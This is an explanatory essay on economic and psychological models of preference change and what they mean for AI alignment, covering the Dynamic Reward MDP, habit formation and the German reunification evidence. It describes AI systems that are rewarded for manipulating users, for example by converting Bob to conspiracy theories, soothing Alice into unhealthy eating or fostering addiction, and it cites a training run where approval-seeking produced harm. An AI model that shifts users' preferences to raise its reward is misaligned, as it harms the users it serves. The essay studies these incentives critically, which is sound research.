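# Models of Preference Change from Economics and Psychology in AI Alignment

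## What does an AI agent's model of changing preferences contain?

A model of preference change describes, usually mathematically, how a person's likes and wants change over time. Economists built some of these models to explain why past consumption raises present demand, as it does with cigarettes. Psychologists built others to explain why people come to like things they encounter often, or why the pleasure of a pay rise wears off. In this literature, a preference is a person's ranking or rating of outcomes at a given time, as distinct from the choice it helps to produce. Economists call a preference endogenous when it depends on the person's own past consumption, surroundings or institutions. Anyone who can alter those surroundings can also alter the preference.

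Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, need models of preference change because many AI systems now interact with the same person repeatedly. A recommender feed or chatbot that plans several steps ahead relies on predicting how its user will respond. The human model is the part of the system's world model that makes this prediction. It covers how the person's preferences, beliefs and choices react to what the system does. A system can learn a human model implicitly in training, without designers writing one down, because it helps to predict reward.

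Most training methods treat preferences as fixed. Developers fit a single reward function (a rule that assigns a number to each outcome) to people's ratings or choices, then train the system to score highly on it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) repeats an older warning that changing preferences are still an open problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots on human ratings.

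*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and constant encouragement to eat well would satisfy her less than having her health worries soothed. The policy with the highest reward therefore soothes her and goes along with her eating fast food. Alice ends up sincerely content, though the Alice who made the original request might find the result horrifying.

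In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a conference talk, Carroll (2024) described a related result from an actual training run. After further training to earn thumbs-up ratings, a safety-trained model received higher reward but also behaved harmfully in rare cases. In his example, the AI's memory recorded that the user had a methamphetamine addiction. This is evidence that training for approval can produce harm, but it doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed, and a formal model has to distinguish the two.

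### From one reward function to many

The usual starting point is the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard formal model of decisions made in sequence. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R(s, a, s′). A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The optimal policy maximises the expected total reward over H steps:

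E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], for t = 0, …, H − 1

H is the horizon, the number of future steps whose reward the system counts. A myopic system counts one.

Carroll and colleagues extend this to the Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, by adding a set Θ of cognitive states. A cognitive state θ contains everything in the person that affects how they rate an outcome, including tastes, beliefs and moods. The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) now covers both the world and the person. Each θ has its own reward function, R(s, a, s′; θ), so the same person can rate the same event differently at different times.

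They deliberately use a practical definition of a person's reward function: whatever the best available reward-learning technique would return if applied to that person now. If the technique cannot filter out hunger, a passing mood or a false belief, a change in any of these counts as a change in the reward function. They accept that this is untidy, and separating what a person wants from what the person believes is itself a hard problem.

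An ordinary MDP could include θ in the state and keep a single reward function, but the DR-MDP paper argues that someone would still have to decide whose rating goes into the sum when Alice-before and Alice-after disagree about a step. The obvious choice is to rate each step by the θ of that moment, but this is one of several possible objectives, and a troublesome one. Once a designer has chosen an objective, any DR-MDP reduces to an ordinary MDP, provided the state can record the whole history.

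### The slot for a human model

By the ordinary rule for joint probabilities, the transition rule splits into two factors:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) = P(s′ | s, θ, a) × P(θ′ | s, θ, a, s′)

The factor for s′ describes the outside world, including what the person clicks, buys or types. The factor for θ′ describes how the person changes, and a model from economics or psychology supplies this factor. For example, a habit-formation model would include a running total of past consumption in θ and increase it with each purchase.

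Carroll and colleagues do not specify what an agent's model of changing preferences contains. They assume that the designer already knows the reward functions and their dynamics. They argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because if nobody can say what the system should maximise even with perfect knowledge of the person, then ignorance is not the source of the difficulty. This is a fair defence of a paper about objectives, but the assumption is little use for predicting what a particular system will do to its users, which depends on the system's own model of how their preferences change.

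The toy examples stipulate how preferences change. One adapts Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, so that a human player likes some chores better than others. The player's preference is a number θ between 0 and 1. Each onion the player delivers earns θ points of enjoyment and each plate earns 1 − θ, on top of the game score. Doing a chore makes the player like it more. After an onion, θ becomes (1 + θ)/2, and after a plate it becomes θ/2. A player who starts at 0, caring only for plates, reaches 0.5 after one onion, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. A dish needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes onions can earn up to two points more per dish. A robot partner that maximises the player's enjoyment, judged at each moment by the player's preferences at that moment, does best to block the plates until the player gives in and carries onions.

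*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models preference change differently. A platform repeatedly retrains a generative model on the outputs that users pick, and a vector of length at most 1 represents each user's tastes. After each round of retraining, that vector moves gradually towards the features of the model's new outputs. Exposure to outputs changes users' preferences in this model, whereas in the kitchen the player's own actions change them. This means the platform can manipulate users just by changing what they see, while the robot can shift the player's preferences only by changing what the player does.

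*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) recasts alignment as a problem of controlling how preferences evolve. It surveys models in which preferences drift slowly, shift temporarily with hunger or emotion, or jump abruptly from one regime to another, as well as reference-dependent models, in which a person's expectations change what counts as a gain or a loss. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) offers a causal diagram in which preference and behaviour cause each other, and a person's abilities and surroundings affect both. A modeller can use such a diagram to choose which variables to include, but needs other sources to determine the size and speed of the effects.

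One reward number per cognitive state may also be too few. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) reports longitudinal studies in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. A reward function fitted to usage alone would show their satisfaction growing.

Carroll and colleagues sketch how a system could learn the missing factor from data. It would gather records from many people, assume that any two people in the same cognitive state rate things alike and change alike, and estimate both the ratings and the changes. They assume that cognitive states can be observed. The closest procedure they knew of, from earlier work by Carroll and others, instead inferred preferences from each user's history, and its experiments used simulated users.

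### Whose rating counts

Even if the agent has a model of how preferences change, its designer must still decide which version of the person's preferences to use to score each step. The table lists three objectives and the existing practice that Carroll and colleagues think comes closest to each. They acknowledge that these matches depend on strong simplifications.

| Objective | Total that the system maximises | Who scores each step | Closest practice |
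|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ) | the person as they are at that step | recommenders that learn by reinforcement from engagement, such as clicks |
| Initial reward | Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀) | the person as they were at the start | learning a user's reward function once, then optimising it over a long interaction |
| Final reward | Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ_H) | the person as they are at the end | RLHF, where raters judge a reply after reading it |

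To say that a system influenced someone, one also needs a baseline. The authors use an inaction policy, which always takes a "no-operation" action. Left to that policy, the person's cognitive states follow some probability distribution over sequences, the natural reward evolution. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it does so:

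P(θ₀, …, θ at step H − 1 | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ at step H − 1 | inaction), for every optimal π*

This definition covers both good and bad influence, so a successful tutor or therapy chatbot meets it. The incentive also exists when the best policy changes people only as a side effect that adds nothing to the reward. Earlier definitions, which use causal diagrams, exclude such side effects. The DR-MDP also does not distinguish between preference change, permissible preference change and outright manipulation, as Franklin and colleagues do.

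The baseline is harder to define in practice than in theory. For a social media feed, "doing nothing" might mean showing posts in reverse chronological order, recommending posts at random, or having no platform at all. Researchers have used each of these baselines, and the same feed could count as influential compared with one but not another.

### The conspiracy example

The paper's main example concerns Bob, who can be in a natural or an influenced cognitive state. At each step, the system either shows him conspiracy theories, which puts him in the influenced state for the next step, or does nothing, which returns him to the natural state. Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 in the natural state and +100 in the influenced state. A second example, about an AI personal trainer, has the same mathematical structure and gives the values for doing nothing, which are 10 in the natural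 state and −100 in the influenced state.

Under real-time reward, an agent that starts with natural Bob and does nothing throughout earns 10H over a horizon of H steps. An agent that always shows him conspiracies earns −100 on the first step and +100 on each later one, for a total of 100H − 200. Showing conspiracies earns more when 90H exceeds 200, which happens at horizons of three or more steps.

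| Horizon H | Do nothing | Always influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Mixed plans do not help, since every switch between the two states subtracts 100 points. A system that looks three or more steps ahead therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist against his initial wishes, while one that looks two steps ahead leaves him alone.

Initial reward gives a different answer. It scores every step by natural Bob's preferences, so conspiracies are always worth −100 and the best policy does nothing. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy keeps him one, and would push him back if he recovered. This is called reward lock-in. Optimizing initial reward can also change the preferences it starts from. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet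 but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that optimizes for his initial preferences talks him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he would then rate each step at −10.

Final reward is the most permissive of the three. Even at a horizon of one step, showing Bob a conspiracy theory influences him so that he rates the step +100 in retrospect, compared with 10 for inaction.

Real-time reward favours converting Bob because, by his ratings, he gains far more than he loses. The authors object that this treats ratings by different selves as if they lay on one scale and could be added up, which philosophers and economists have long disputed. In their smaller example, one version of a person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the other rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both versions prefer inaction, but real-time reward favours influence at every step except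 the last because the second version gives higher ratings.

In the personal trainer example, Diana is tired on the couch and does not want a nudge to exercise, but once energised she is glad of nudges, even in retrospect. Many people who object to converting Bob would be inclined to approve of nudging Diana. The two cases have the same numbers, though, so an objective that depends only on the mathematical structure cannot match both judgments.

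### When a long horizon guarantees influence

Theorem 1 of Carroll and colleagues generalizes Bob's arithmetic by giving a sufficient condition for real-time reward to create an influence incentive whenever the horizon is long enough. It applies to finite problems with deterministic transitions and exactly two cognitive states, N, where the person starts, and I, where the person has been influenced. The person reaches I only if the system takes a particular influence action in a particular reachable state. The person cannot then return to N.

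Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the long-run average real-time reward per step under policy π, starting from state s and cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the initial state and s* the state that immediately follows the influence action. If some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s*, I) − max r̄(π′, s₀, N) > ε

for a positive ε, where the maximum runs over all policies π′ that never bring about I, then for every sufficiently large H all optimal policies influence the person. In words: if the changed person can be kept better pleased, on average and indefinitely, than the unchanged person ever could be, a system with enough foresight will make the change.

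The proof follows the intuition about up-front losses. It uses a policy that reaches the influence action as fast as possible and then behaves like π. Any loss on the way is a fixed amount, so its effect on the long-run average shrinks to zero. The policy's lead over any policy that does not influence the person therefore eventually grows by more than ε per step. A finite problem has only finitely many such policies, so at some horizon this policy outperforms them all.

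The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, because he reverts when the system stops. If his conversion were permanent, the theorem would apply, because the influenced state yields 100 per step compared with 10, which satisfies the condition by a wide margin.

The theorem requires that the change last and that the extra satisfaction last with it, and both are empirical claims about people. An example in the paper's appendix shows what happens when the satisfaction fades. Influence gives a reward of -10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on downwards, while inaction gives a steady 1. Influence is optimal only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps. Lengthening the horizon from 10 steps to 20 would therefore remove the incentive to influence, whereas it would increase the incentive if Bob were permanently converted.

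Short horizons are not safe either. Clickbait raises engagement now but erodes the user's trust later, so a recommender serves it only if its horizon is short. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They add that a longer horizon could let the recommender influence users in slower ways, such as by building an addiction.

How a system will try to influence its users thus depends on facts that the DR-MDP takes as given: whether an induced taste persists or decays, whether it grows from acting or merely from seeing, and whether it leaves the person more satisfied. Economists and psychologists have proposed many human models that answer these questions. Which of them does the evidence support, and what manipulation should designers expect from a system that plans with one?

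## Do tastes change, or only circumstances?

The DR-MDP gives a person a separate reward function for each cognitive state. Many economists would object to this because they hold that a person's tastes stay the same, and that apparent changes of taste come from changes in prices, income, information or skill. If they are right, Bob the conspiracy theorist still has the same tastes, and only his circumstances have changed.

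For a long time, most economists set this question aside. *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs, 2016), a survey of the field, quotes Milton Friedman's view that the formation of wants is "the province of the psychologist". Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, went further and argued that psychologists had nothing to explain either, because tastes are stable over time and similar between people. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same to everyone. They conceded that nobody could prove this directly, and asked readers to judge it by how much behaviour it explains. They objected that economists who attribute a change in behaviour to a change in taste give up on explaining it.

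### Music, heroin and consumption capital

In Stigler and Becker's model, people do not get utility from goods directly. They combine goods with time and skill to produce what they really want, such as the appreciation of music. The utility function U(M, Z) never changes, where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else. A listener produces appreciation from hours of listening, t, and a stock of "music capital", S:

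M = M(t, S)

Past listening and education add to S, and a larger S makes each hour more productive. The cost to the listener of one more unit of appreciation, its shadow price, is

π = w / MP − A

where w is the hourly wage, MP is the appreciation that an extra hour produces, and A is the value of the future time that today's listening will save. As capital builds up, MP rises and the price tends to fall, at least for younger listeners. The listener then consumes more appreciation for the same reason that anyone buys more of something when it gets cheaper.

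With heroin the signs are reversed, because each dose a user takes to produce euphoria reduces the stock of "euphoric capital" (S). Euphoria becomes more expensive and the user consumes less of it, but heroin use can still rise. Suppose that euphoria equals heroin multiplied by S, that S falls from 1 to ½, and that the user ignores effects on the future. The price of euphoria then doubles. If the elasticity of demand for euphoria is ½, the user cuts back from 10 units of euphoria to about 7.1, which takes about 14.1 units of heroin instead of 10. If the elasticity is 2, euphoria falls to 2.5 units and heroin use falls to 5.

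In Stigler and Becker's model, therefore, demand that is insensitive to price produces addiction, which reverses the common view that addiction makes demand insensitive. The model implies that taxing a harmfully addictive good mostly takes money from addicts and does little to reduce their use. Becker later developed this approach into a theory of rational addiction.

Their account of advertising is more relevant to AI systems that persuade. John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that advertising creates wants, but Stigler and Becker replied that it changes prices. A household that buys x units of a product obtains Z = g(A) · x of what it really wants, such as prestige, where A now stands for advertising and g rises with it. If the product costs p, a unit of prestige costs p / g(A), so more advertising makes prestige cheaper. But g rises whenever the household believes that the product delivers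 more, "correctly or incorrectly". In the model, a successful lie therefore has the same effect as a price cut. That may not matter for forecasting sales, but it makes the model a poor guide to whether the customer is better off.

### Semantics for behaviour, substance for welfare

Critics soon pointed out that hidden capital can be as arbitrary as hidden tastes. Jacobs cites Tyler Cowen, who saw little difference between saying that listening changes the taste for music and that it changes music's ability to produce relaxation. Joel Sobel objected that the modeller can freely choose the level of capital, the production function and even the commodities. Jacobs concludes that the approach in its pure form is practically irrefutable, though he finds the same fault in appeals to unexplained changes of taste. Any sequence of choices fits stable preferences if those preferences are complicated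 enough. An experiment cannot isolate the question either, because any test of stable preferences has to assume that people choose rationally, and any test of rationality has to assume that preferences are stable.

Robert Pollak, an economist who had modelled habits since 1970, gave the most useful reply in *Endogenous tastes in demand and welfare analysis* (1978) and restated it in *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics* (2002). He argued that it is "mere semantics" whether an unobserved difference lies in people's tastes or in their household technology when explaining behaviour, but that the choice can decide whether a policy appears to help or harm people when judging welfare.

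Albert and Hahnel's *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics* quotes Pollak's distinction between conditional and unconditional preferences. Conditional preferences rank the options open to a person whose history is already fixed, while unconditional preferences rank combinations of options and histories. A smoker's purchases show how much the smoker will give up for cigarettes, but not whether it is better to be a smoker with cigarettes or a non-smoker without them. A welfare judgment requires that second comparison. Pollak held that nobody can infer unconditional preferences from market behaviour.

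The reception of Becker's later work supports the point about semantics, because two specialists place the same equations on opposite sides of the dispute. Pollak writes that Becker's 1988 paper with Kevin Murphy on addiction rejects stable preferences. Jacobs writes that the paper uses the formal approach of 1977, and that this approach is mathematically equivalent to a model in which people form habits and foresee them.

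### If tastes vary, what counts as an improvement?

Other economists accepted that tastes change and asked how this affects judgments of welfare. In a 1953–54 article quoted by Jacobs, John Harsanyi reasoned that propaganda and education can change wants at fairly low cost, so a community has to divide its resources between satisfying existing wants and "measures for changing these wants". Jacobs calls this attitude relaxed and probably naive, and notes that Marxist critics in particular thought it would let interest groups manipulate what people want. A designer who lets an AI system choose between satisfying a user's wants and changing them faces Harsanyi's problem on a smaller scale.

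In 1971 Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed a way to compare outcomes when tastes change. His model has two goods, and a person's tastes in each period depend on what they consumed in the period before. He ranked one bundle of goods above another if the person could move from the second to the first through a finite series of steps, each of which seemed an improvement at the time.

Albert and Hahnel quote Pollak's counterexample. A non-smoker would refuse to go straight to three packs a day, but might like the idea of half a pack. Once used to half a pack, they might prefer a whole one, and so on up to three. Every step passes von Weizsäcker's test, yet Pollak was "loath to conclude" that the heavy smoker is better off. He thought the example showed only that the smoker had failed to understand how habits form. The same objection applies to an AI system that asks for the user's approval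 at each small step, because a user who approves every step may not approve of the end result.

One alternative is to ask whether the person would accept the whole change if they took full account of its effect on their tastes. Pollak found this awkward because his habit models assume that people do not look ahead. Albert and Hahnel see no difficulty, since people sometimes do choose with their future tastes in mind, as when someone works at learning to enjoy poetry. They build on the economist Herbert Gintis, who argued that people have preferences about which preferences to have. The test is attractive for an AI adviser, but someone must tell the person accurately what they would become, and that may be the adviser itself.

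Samuel Bowles extended the argument from individuals to institutions. In 1998 he argued that markets influence people's values, tastes and personalities as well as allocating goods, so an economist who takes wants as given leaves out part of what a market does. Jacobs describes a model by Hahnel and Albert in which people adapt their tastes towards whatever is cheap. If something distorts prices in the model, people's tastes adapt to the distorted prices and make the distortion worse.

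The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List offered a different mechanism in *Where do preferences come from?* (2013). In their theory a person ranks options by those of their properties that are motivationally salient, meaning the ones that currently move the person. Let M be the set of salient properties. Then

x is at least as good as y under M if and only if {salient properties of x} ≥ {salient properties of y}

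where ≥ is a fixed ranking of sets of properties. Suppose a diner ranks "healthy" above "tasty" and either above nothing at all. If only taste is salient, the diner prefers a burger to a salad. If health becomes salient too, the preference reverses, though the diner may have learned no new fact about either dish.

In this theory, preferences over dishes change, as Bowles would expect, while the ranking underneath stays fixed, as Stigler and Becker would want. The theory also describes influence that involves neither lies nor habit. For example, a shopping assistant could change what a customer prefers just by choosing which true features to mention. The ranking alone cannot settle whether the customer should be judged by the wider or the narrower set of salient properties.

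### East and West Germans after reunification

Much of this dispute relies on invented examples, but the division of Germany supplied evidence on a large scale. For 45 years East Germans had a Communist government that intervened heavily in the economy and redistributed a great deal, while West Germans lived in a market economy. Most people did not choose which side of the border they were on. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005) treated the division as a natural experiment, in which history rather than a researcher assigns people to different conditions.

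Their main data came from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large, representative household survey that added East German households in the spring of 1990. In 1997 and 2002, respondents said how far they thought the state, rather than private parties, should be responsible for people's financial security, for instance in illness or old age. By then East and West Germans lived under the same national government.

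In a passage that Econlib (2005) quotes, the authors reasoned that East and West Germans should not have differed systematically if regimes had no effect on preferences. If Communism did have an effect, people might have either turned against the state or come to rely on it.

East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, even after the researchers controlled for economic incentives. The NBER's summary, *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, quotes the researchers as calling East Germans "much more pro-state". The effect was especially strong in older cohorts, who had lived under Communism for longer, as we would expect if the regime was the cause.

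The gap was closing, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would disappear in one to two generations, extrapolating from only two survey years, five years apart. Their estimate now looks optimistic. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2023) added a wave from 2017 and found that East Germans still had stronger preferences for redistribution 27 years after reunification, and that convergence had slowed considerably. Young East Germans were also more pro-state than young West Germans, which the study attributes to transmission from one generation to the next.

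Several rival explanations deserve attention:

- **Self-interest.** East Germany was poorer, so its people stood to gain more from redistribution. The controls for economic incentives address this, but they cannot fully capture how insecure someone expects the future to be. Some comparisons of other formerly Communist countries with Western ones give self-interest the leading role.
- **Hardship after 1990.** Many East Germans lost their jobs in the transition, and that experience could have increased support for the state by itself. The age pattern does not exclude this, because older workers had the least time to start again.
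- **Who lived where.** The regions may already have differed before 1945, and millions of people left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. If those who left were the keenest on markets, the East would have been more pro-state even if the regime changed nobody's mind.
- **Changed beliefs.** The NBER summary mentions indoctrination in schools as a possible channel. A person taught that states provide well and markets do not may want the same security as anyone else, and simply disagree about how to get it.

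Stigler and Becker's theory could also explain much of the result. In 1977 they predicted that a permanent change in surroundings would alter the behaviour of the young more than that of the old, because older people have more capital suited to the old environment and fewer years in which to profit from replacing it. This is consistent with the stronger effect in older cohorts. The effect in young people who grew up after reunification is harder to explain, unless they inherited the capital from their parents. Adjustments like this lead critics to call the theory irrefutable.

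The German evidence strongly supports the claim that surroundings shape stated preferences and that the effect can outlast its cause by decades. An agent that models people as unaffected by their environment would predict East Germans' answers badly. But we can't tell from this evidence whether to describe the lasting difference as a new taste or as the same taste with a different stock.

### One utility with a stock, or many reward functions

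The choice of description matters for an AI agent because the agent optimises whichever description is chosen. Suppose a music assistant picks one album, either pop or opera, for each of two evenings. The listener starts with an untrained ear, and an evening of opera trains it before the next. Pop is worth 5 whether or not the ear is trained. Opera is worth 2 to an untrained ear and 9 to a trained one.

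A designer following Stigler and Becker would write a single utility function u(c, S), where c is the album and S is the stock of training, 0 or 1. The designer of a DR-MDP would write two reward functions, one for the untrained listener and one for the trained listener. Both models predict that a listener who is left alone and thinks only of the current evening picks pop if untrained and opera if trained. The models differ in how they score a plan for both evenings.

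| Plan | u(c, S), summed | Untrained listener scores both evenings | Trained listener scores both evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop, pop | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pop, opera | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Opera, pop | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Opera, opera | 11 | 4 | 18 |

With a single utility function, the best plan is opera on both evenings. Compared with pop, opera gives the listener 3 points less on the first evening and 4 more on the second, so the assistant has left the listener 1 point better off. With two reward functions, the untrained listener wants pop throughout and the trained listener wants opera throughout. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous when, as here, no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. A problem with only one reward function cannot be ambiguous in this sense.

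Real-time reward would give the same scores as the first column, since it rates each evening by the listener's state on that evening. A designer who adopts u(c, S) and adds it up over time has therefore chosen real-time reward, perhaps without realizing there was a choice. The same method would count Bob's conversion as a sound investment in "conspiracy capital", because the model would no longer include his earlier preferences as a separate standard for judging it.

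Even the test for influence can give different results depending on how the designer models training. In the version with two reward functions, opera on the first evening counts as influence because it changes the listener's cognitive state. But a designer might regard training as a skill, which affects what an evening of opera produces rather than how the listener rates the result. That designer would record S as part of the outside state, so the listener would have one cognitive state throughout, and no policy could count as influencing it. An audit of the assistant would then find no influence incentive, although the assistant plays the same albums to the same effect.

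Data on nightly choices would not show which version is right. If we subtract 6 from both of the trained listener's ratings, opera is worth 3 and pop −1. The trained listener still prefers opera by 4 points, and every evening's choice is the same as before. But two evenings of opera now total only 5, against 10 for two of pop, so the best plan under u(c, S) is to leave the listener alone. Subtracting 6 turns a cultivated taste that adds to life into something closer to a craving that spoils other pleasures. This is an example of Pollak's problem of unconditional preferences, because the choices reveal how the listener ranks albums in each state but not how the two states compare.

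Choices made in advance are more informative. Stigler and Becker's consumer foresees how capital will grow, so with the original numbers an informed listener would take up opera without any help. If someone understands what the training will do and still declines, that is evidence against the single utility function, or at least against those numbers. Bob's refusal would count the same way if he knew how much he would later enjoy the conspiracies. Few recommender systems collect this evidence, because clicks record what a person wants now, not which future tastes they would accept.

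Kanwal and Tran suggest dividing preferences into four layers: short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity and values. A designer could use the more durable layers to evaluate changes in the fleeting ones, much as Gintis's preferences about preferences would, so the model could still contain a basis for criticizing those changes. The listener who values learning might then endorse the opera evenings, and Bob, if he values accuracy, could reject the conspiracies even while enjoying them. The German findings suggest that the more durable layers do change slowly, over decades. But they also show that a sufficiently pervasive environment can change them, and a system that did so would alter the standard for evaluating wants as well as the wants themselves.

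## How do habits form, and how strong are they?

Stigler and Becker's music capital made each hour of listening more productive. Most economists who measure habits use a simpler idea, in which people enjoy only the part of their consumption that exceeds what they have got used to. Enjoyment in period t is

u(cₜ − αhₜ)

where c is consumption, h is the habit stock and α is the strength of the habit. If α is 0, the past has no effect. The stock is a decaying sum of past consumption:

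hₜ₊₁ = λhₜ + cₜ

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the stock that survives from one period to the next. In a DR-MDP, h would be one component of θ. Many empirical studies set λ to 0, so that people compare this period's consumption only with last period's.

### A coffee habit, week by week

Suppose someone with no coffee habit starts drinking coffee, with λ = 0.5 and α = 0.3. The drinker does not look ahead and, at the current price, wants 4 cups a week beyond the 0.3h cups that the habit h absorbs. The drinker therefore buys 4 + 0.3h cups a week.

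| Week | Habit stock | Cups bought | Cups beyond the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 4 |
| 4 | 9.8 | 6.9 | 4 |
| 5 | 11.8 | 7.5 | 4 |
| Long run | 20 | 10 | 4 |

The drinker ends up buying 10 cups a week to get the enjoyment that 4 cups gave at first. If the price then rises and the drinker wants only 3 cups beyond the habit instead of 4, purchases fall from 10 to 9 in the first week, then gradually to 7.5 as the habit stock shrinks. Anyone who measured only the first week would underestimate the full response.

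A drinker who foresees the habit drinks less, because each cup now makes later cups less enjoyable. Suppose the enjoyment of x cups beyond the habit is 4 ln x and each cup costs 1, which gives the short-sighted drinker's purchases in the table. If someone drinks c cups every week, the stock settles at 2c, and 0.4c cups remain beyond the habit. A drinker with foresight who gives future weeks full weight therefore settles at the c that maximises 4 ln(0.4c) − c, which is 4. The short-sighted drinker has the same tastes but climbs to 10 cups a week.

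Some economists use a ratio, u(c / h^α), instead of a difference, and this changes the model's predictions. If u is a logarithm, the ratio version becomes ln c − α ln h. A larger stock still lowers enjoyment, but it does not change how much enjoyment one more cup adds, so it never leads a short-sighted drinker to buy more. The ratio also makes a sudden cut look much less drastic, because it gives every positive amount a value. In the subtractive version, a drinker with a stock of 20 needs 6 cups to satisfy the habit, and the logarithm is undefined at 6 cups or fewer.

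In all these examples the habit is internal, meaning it depends on the person's own past. With an external habit, h is what other people have been consuming, and the person tries to keep up with them. A system could raise a user's external habit by changing whom the user sees, even if the user has consumed nothing.

### Habits as responses to cues

Psychologists usually define a habit as a learned link between a cue and an action. People who repeat an action in the same setting come to do it whenever they are in that setting, largely regardless of how much they value it at the time. For example, a commuter might turn toward the office out of habit on a day off, without wanting to be at work.

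Gao (2024), in *Quantity Limits on Addictive Goods*, adds cues to equations much like the ones above, building on a model by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. Past use again adds up to a decaying stock, but here the stock raises the chance that a cue, such as an advertisement, will trigger compulsive consumption. A triggered person consumes the maximum available, whatever they would otherwise have chosen. Gao points out that people with a long history of use need not enjoy the good any more than they once did.

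The two accounts lead to different predictions when something changes:

| Change | Habit stock | Cue and action |
|---|---|---|
| The price rises | Consumption falls at once, then falls further as the stock shrinks | Little changes until the person stops to think |
| The person moves to a new setting | The habit moves too, and fades slowly | The habit lapses without its cue, and may return with it |
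| The reward loses its value | Consumption falls at once | The action continues for a while |
| Someone announces a future reward for the action | A person who foresees the habit starts early | Nothing happens before the reward arrives |

Psychologists test for habits by reducing the value of a reward, a method called devaluation. They train a person or animal to perform an action for a certain food, let the subject eat that food until full, and then present the cue again. If the subject still performs the action, the cue, rather than a desire for the food, is causing it. Ordinary consumption records rarely contain such a test. Someone who buys the same coffee every morning may want it more because of past coffees, or may buy it just because they pass the same café.

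### Why household and national data disagree

Economists usually estimate α by checking whether growth in consumption carries over from one period to the next. When the stock lasts a single period, the model implies approximately

growth in cₜ = α × growth in cₜ₋₁ + other influences

where the other influences include income, interest rates and changes in the household. If α is 0.4, a 10 per cent rise in spending last year leads to a rise of about 4 per cent this year, other things being equal.

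*Habit formation in consumption* (Havránek, Rusnák and Sokolova, 2017) collects 597 estimates of α from 81 published studies. The mean is 0.4, but studies of aggregate data, such as national consumption, average 0.6, while studies of households average 0.1. The gap is still 0.5 after controlling for 30 features of the studies, including the country, the statistical method and the frequency of the data.

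The 2015 version also separates the two meanings of the habit stock:

| Mean estimate of α | Own past consumption | Other people's consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Household data | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Aggregate data | 0.46 | 0.71 |

On these figures, household studies find almost no internal habit on average. The 0.40 figure for external habits comes from only 36 estimates, so it is weak evidence that people mainly keep up with their neighbours.

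Selective publication does not seem to explain the gap between estimates from household surveys and estimates from national totals. Havránek and colleagues found signs that researchers discard estimates below 0, which imply no habit, and estimates above 1, which make no theoretical sense, but the two kinds of omission roughly cancel out. Havránek and colleagues attribute the gap to what each kind of data leaves out. Household surveys often cover a few years and only part of spending, typically food, whereas national totals cover long periods but ignore differences between people. Survey errors may also contribute to the gap. If a household overstates its food bill one year, the data show a false rise followed by a false fall, which makes habits look weaker unless the researcher corrects for it.

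The best-known negative result comes from *Habit Formation in Consumer Preferences* (Dynan, 2000), which used data from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families. Dynan found no evidence of habits in annual food spending, and the result held under several changes to the model and for broader measures of spending that she constructed from the survey.

Other household studies did find habit effects. *A Test of the Habit Formation Hypothesis Using Household Data* estimated demand for seventeen goods from both household and time-series data. The effects were much smaller in the household data but highly significant. *Consumption and Habits*, which followed Spanish households, found habits in food at home, transport and services, but only after allowing for permanent differences between households.

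Estimates of habit strength also depend on the length of the period. Havránek and colleagues found that estimates from monthly data are about 0.3 lower than those from data at other frequencies. They explain that many goods last longer than a month, so someone who buys shoes in March is less likely to buy shoes in April. The same is true even of food over a few hours, because a full meal removes the wish for another. An AI system that records behaviour by the hour could therefore estimate a negative α for a good even if the same person is forming a habit of consuming it over months.

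### Brand choices that survive a move

Total spending on food can also hide strong habits. A family may always buy the same brand of coffee, and be willing to pay extra for it, even though its total food bill varies freely from year to year.

In *The evolution of brand preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow combined American consumers' purchases with histories of where those consumers had lived. People who move to a new region face the same product selection, prices and advertising as lifelong residents, so any systematic difference in the brands they buy must come from their pasts. The researchers concluded that experience forms brand preferences, that these preferences are highly persistent, and that they account for 40 per cent of the geographic variation in market shares. They calculated that these preferences would give established firms a durable advantage over new entrants.

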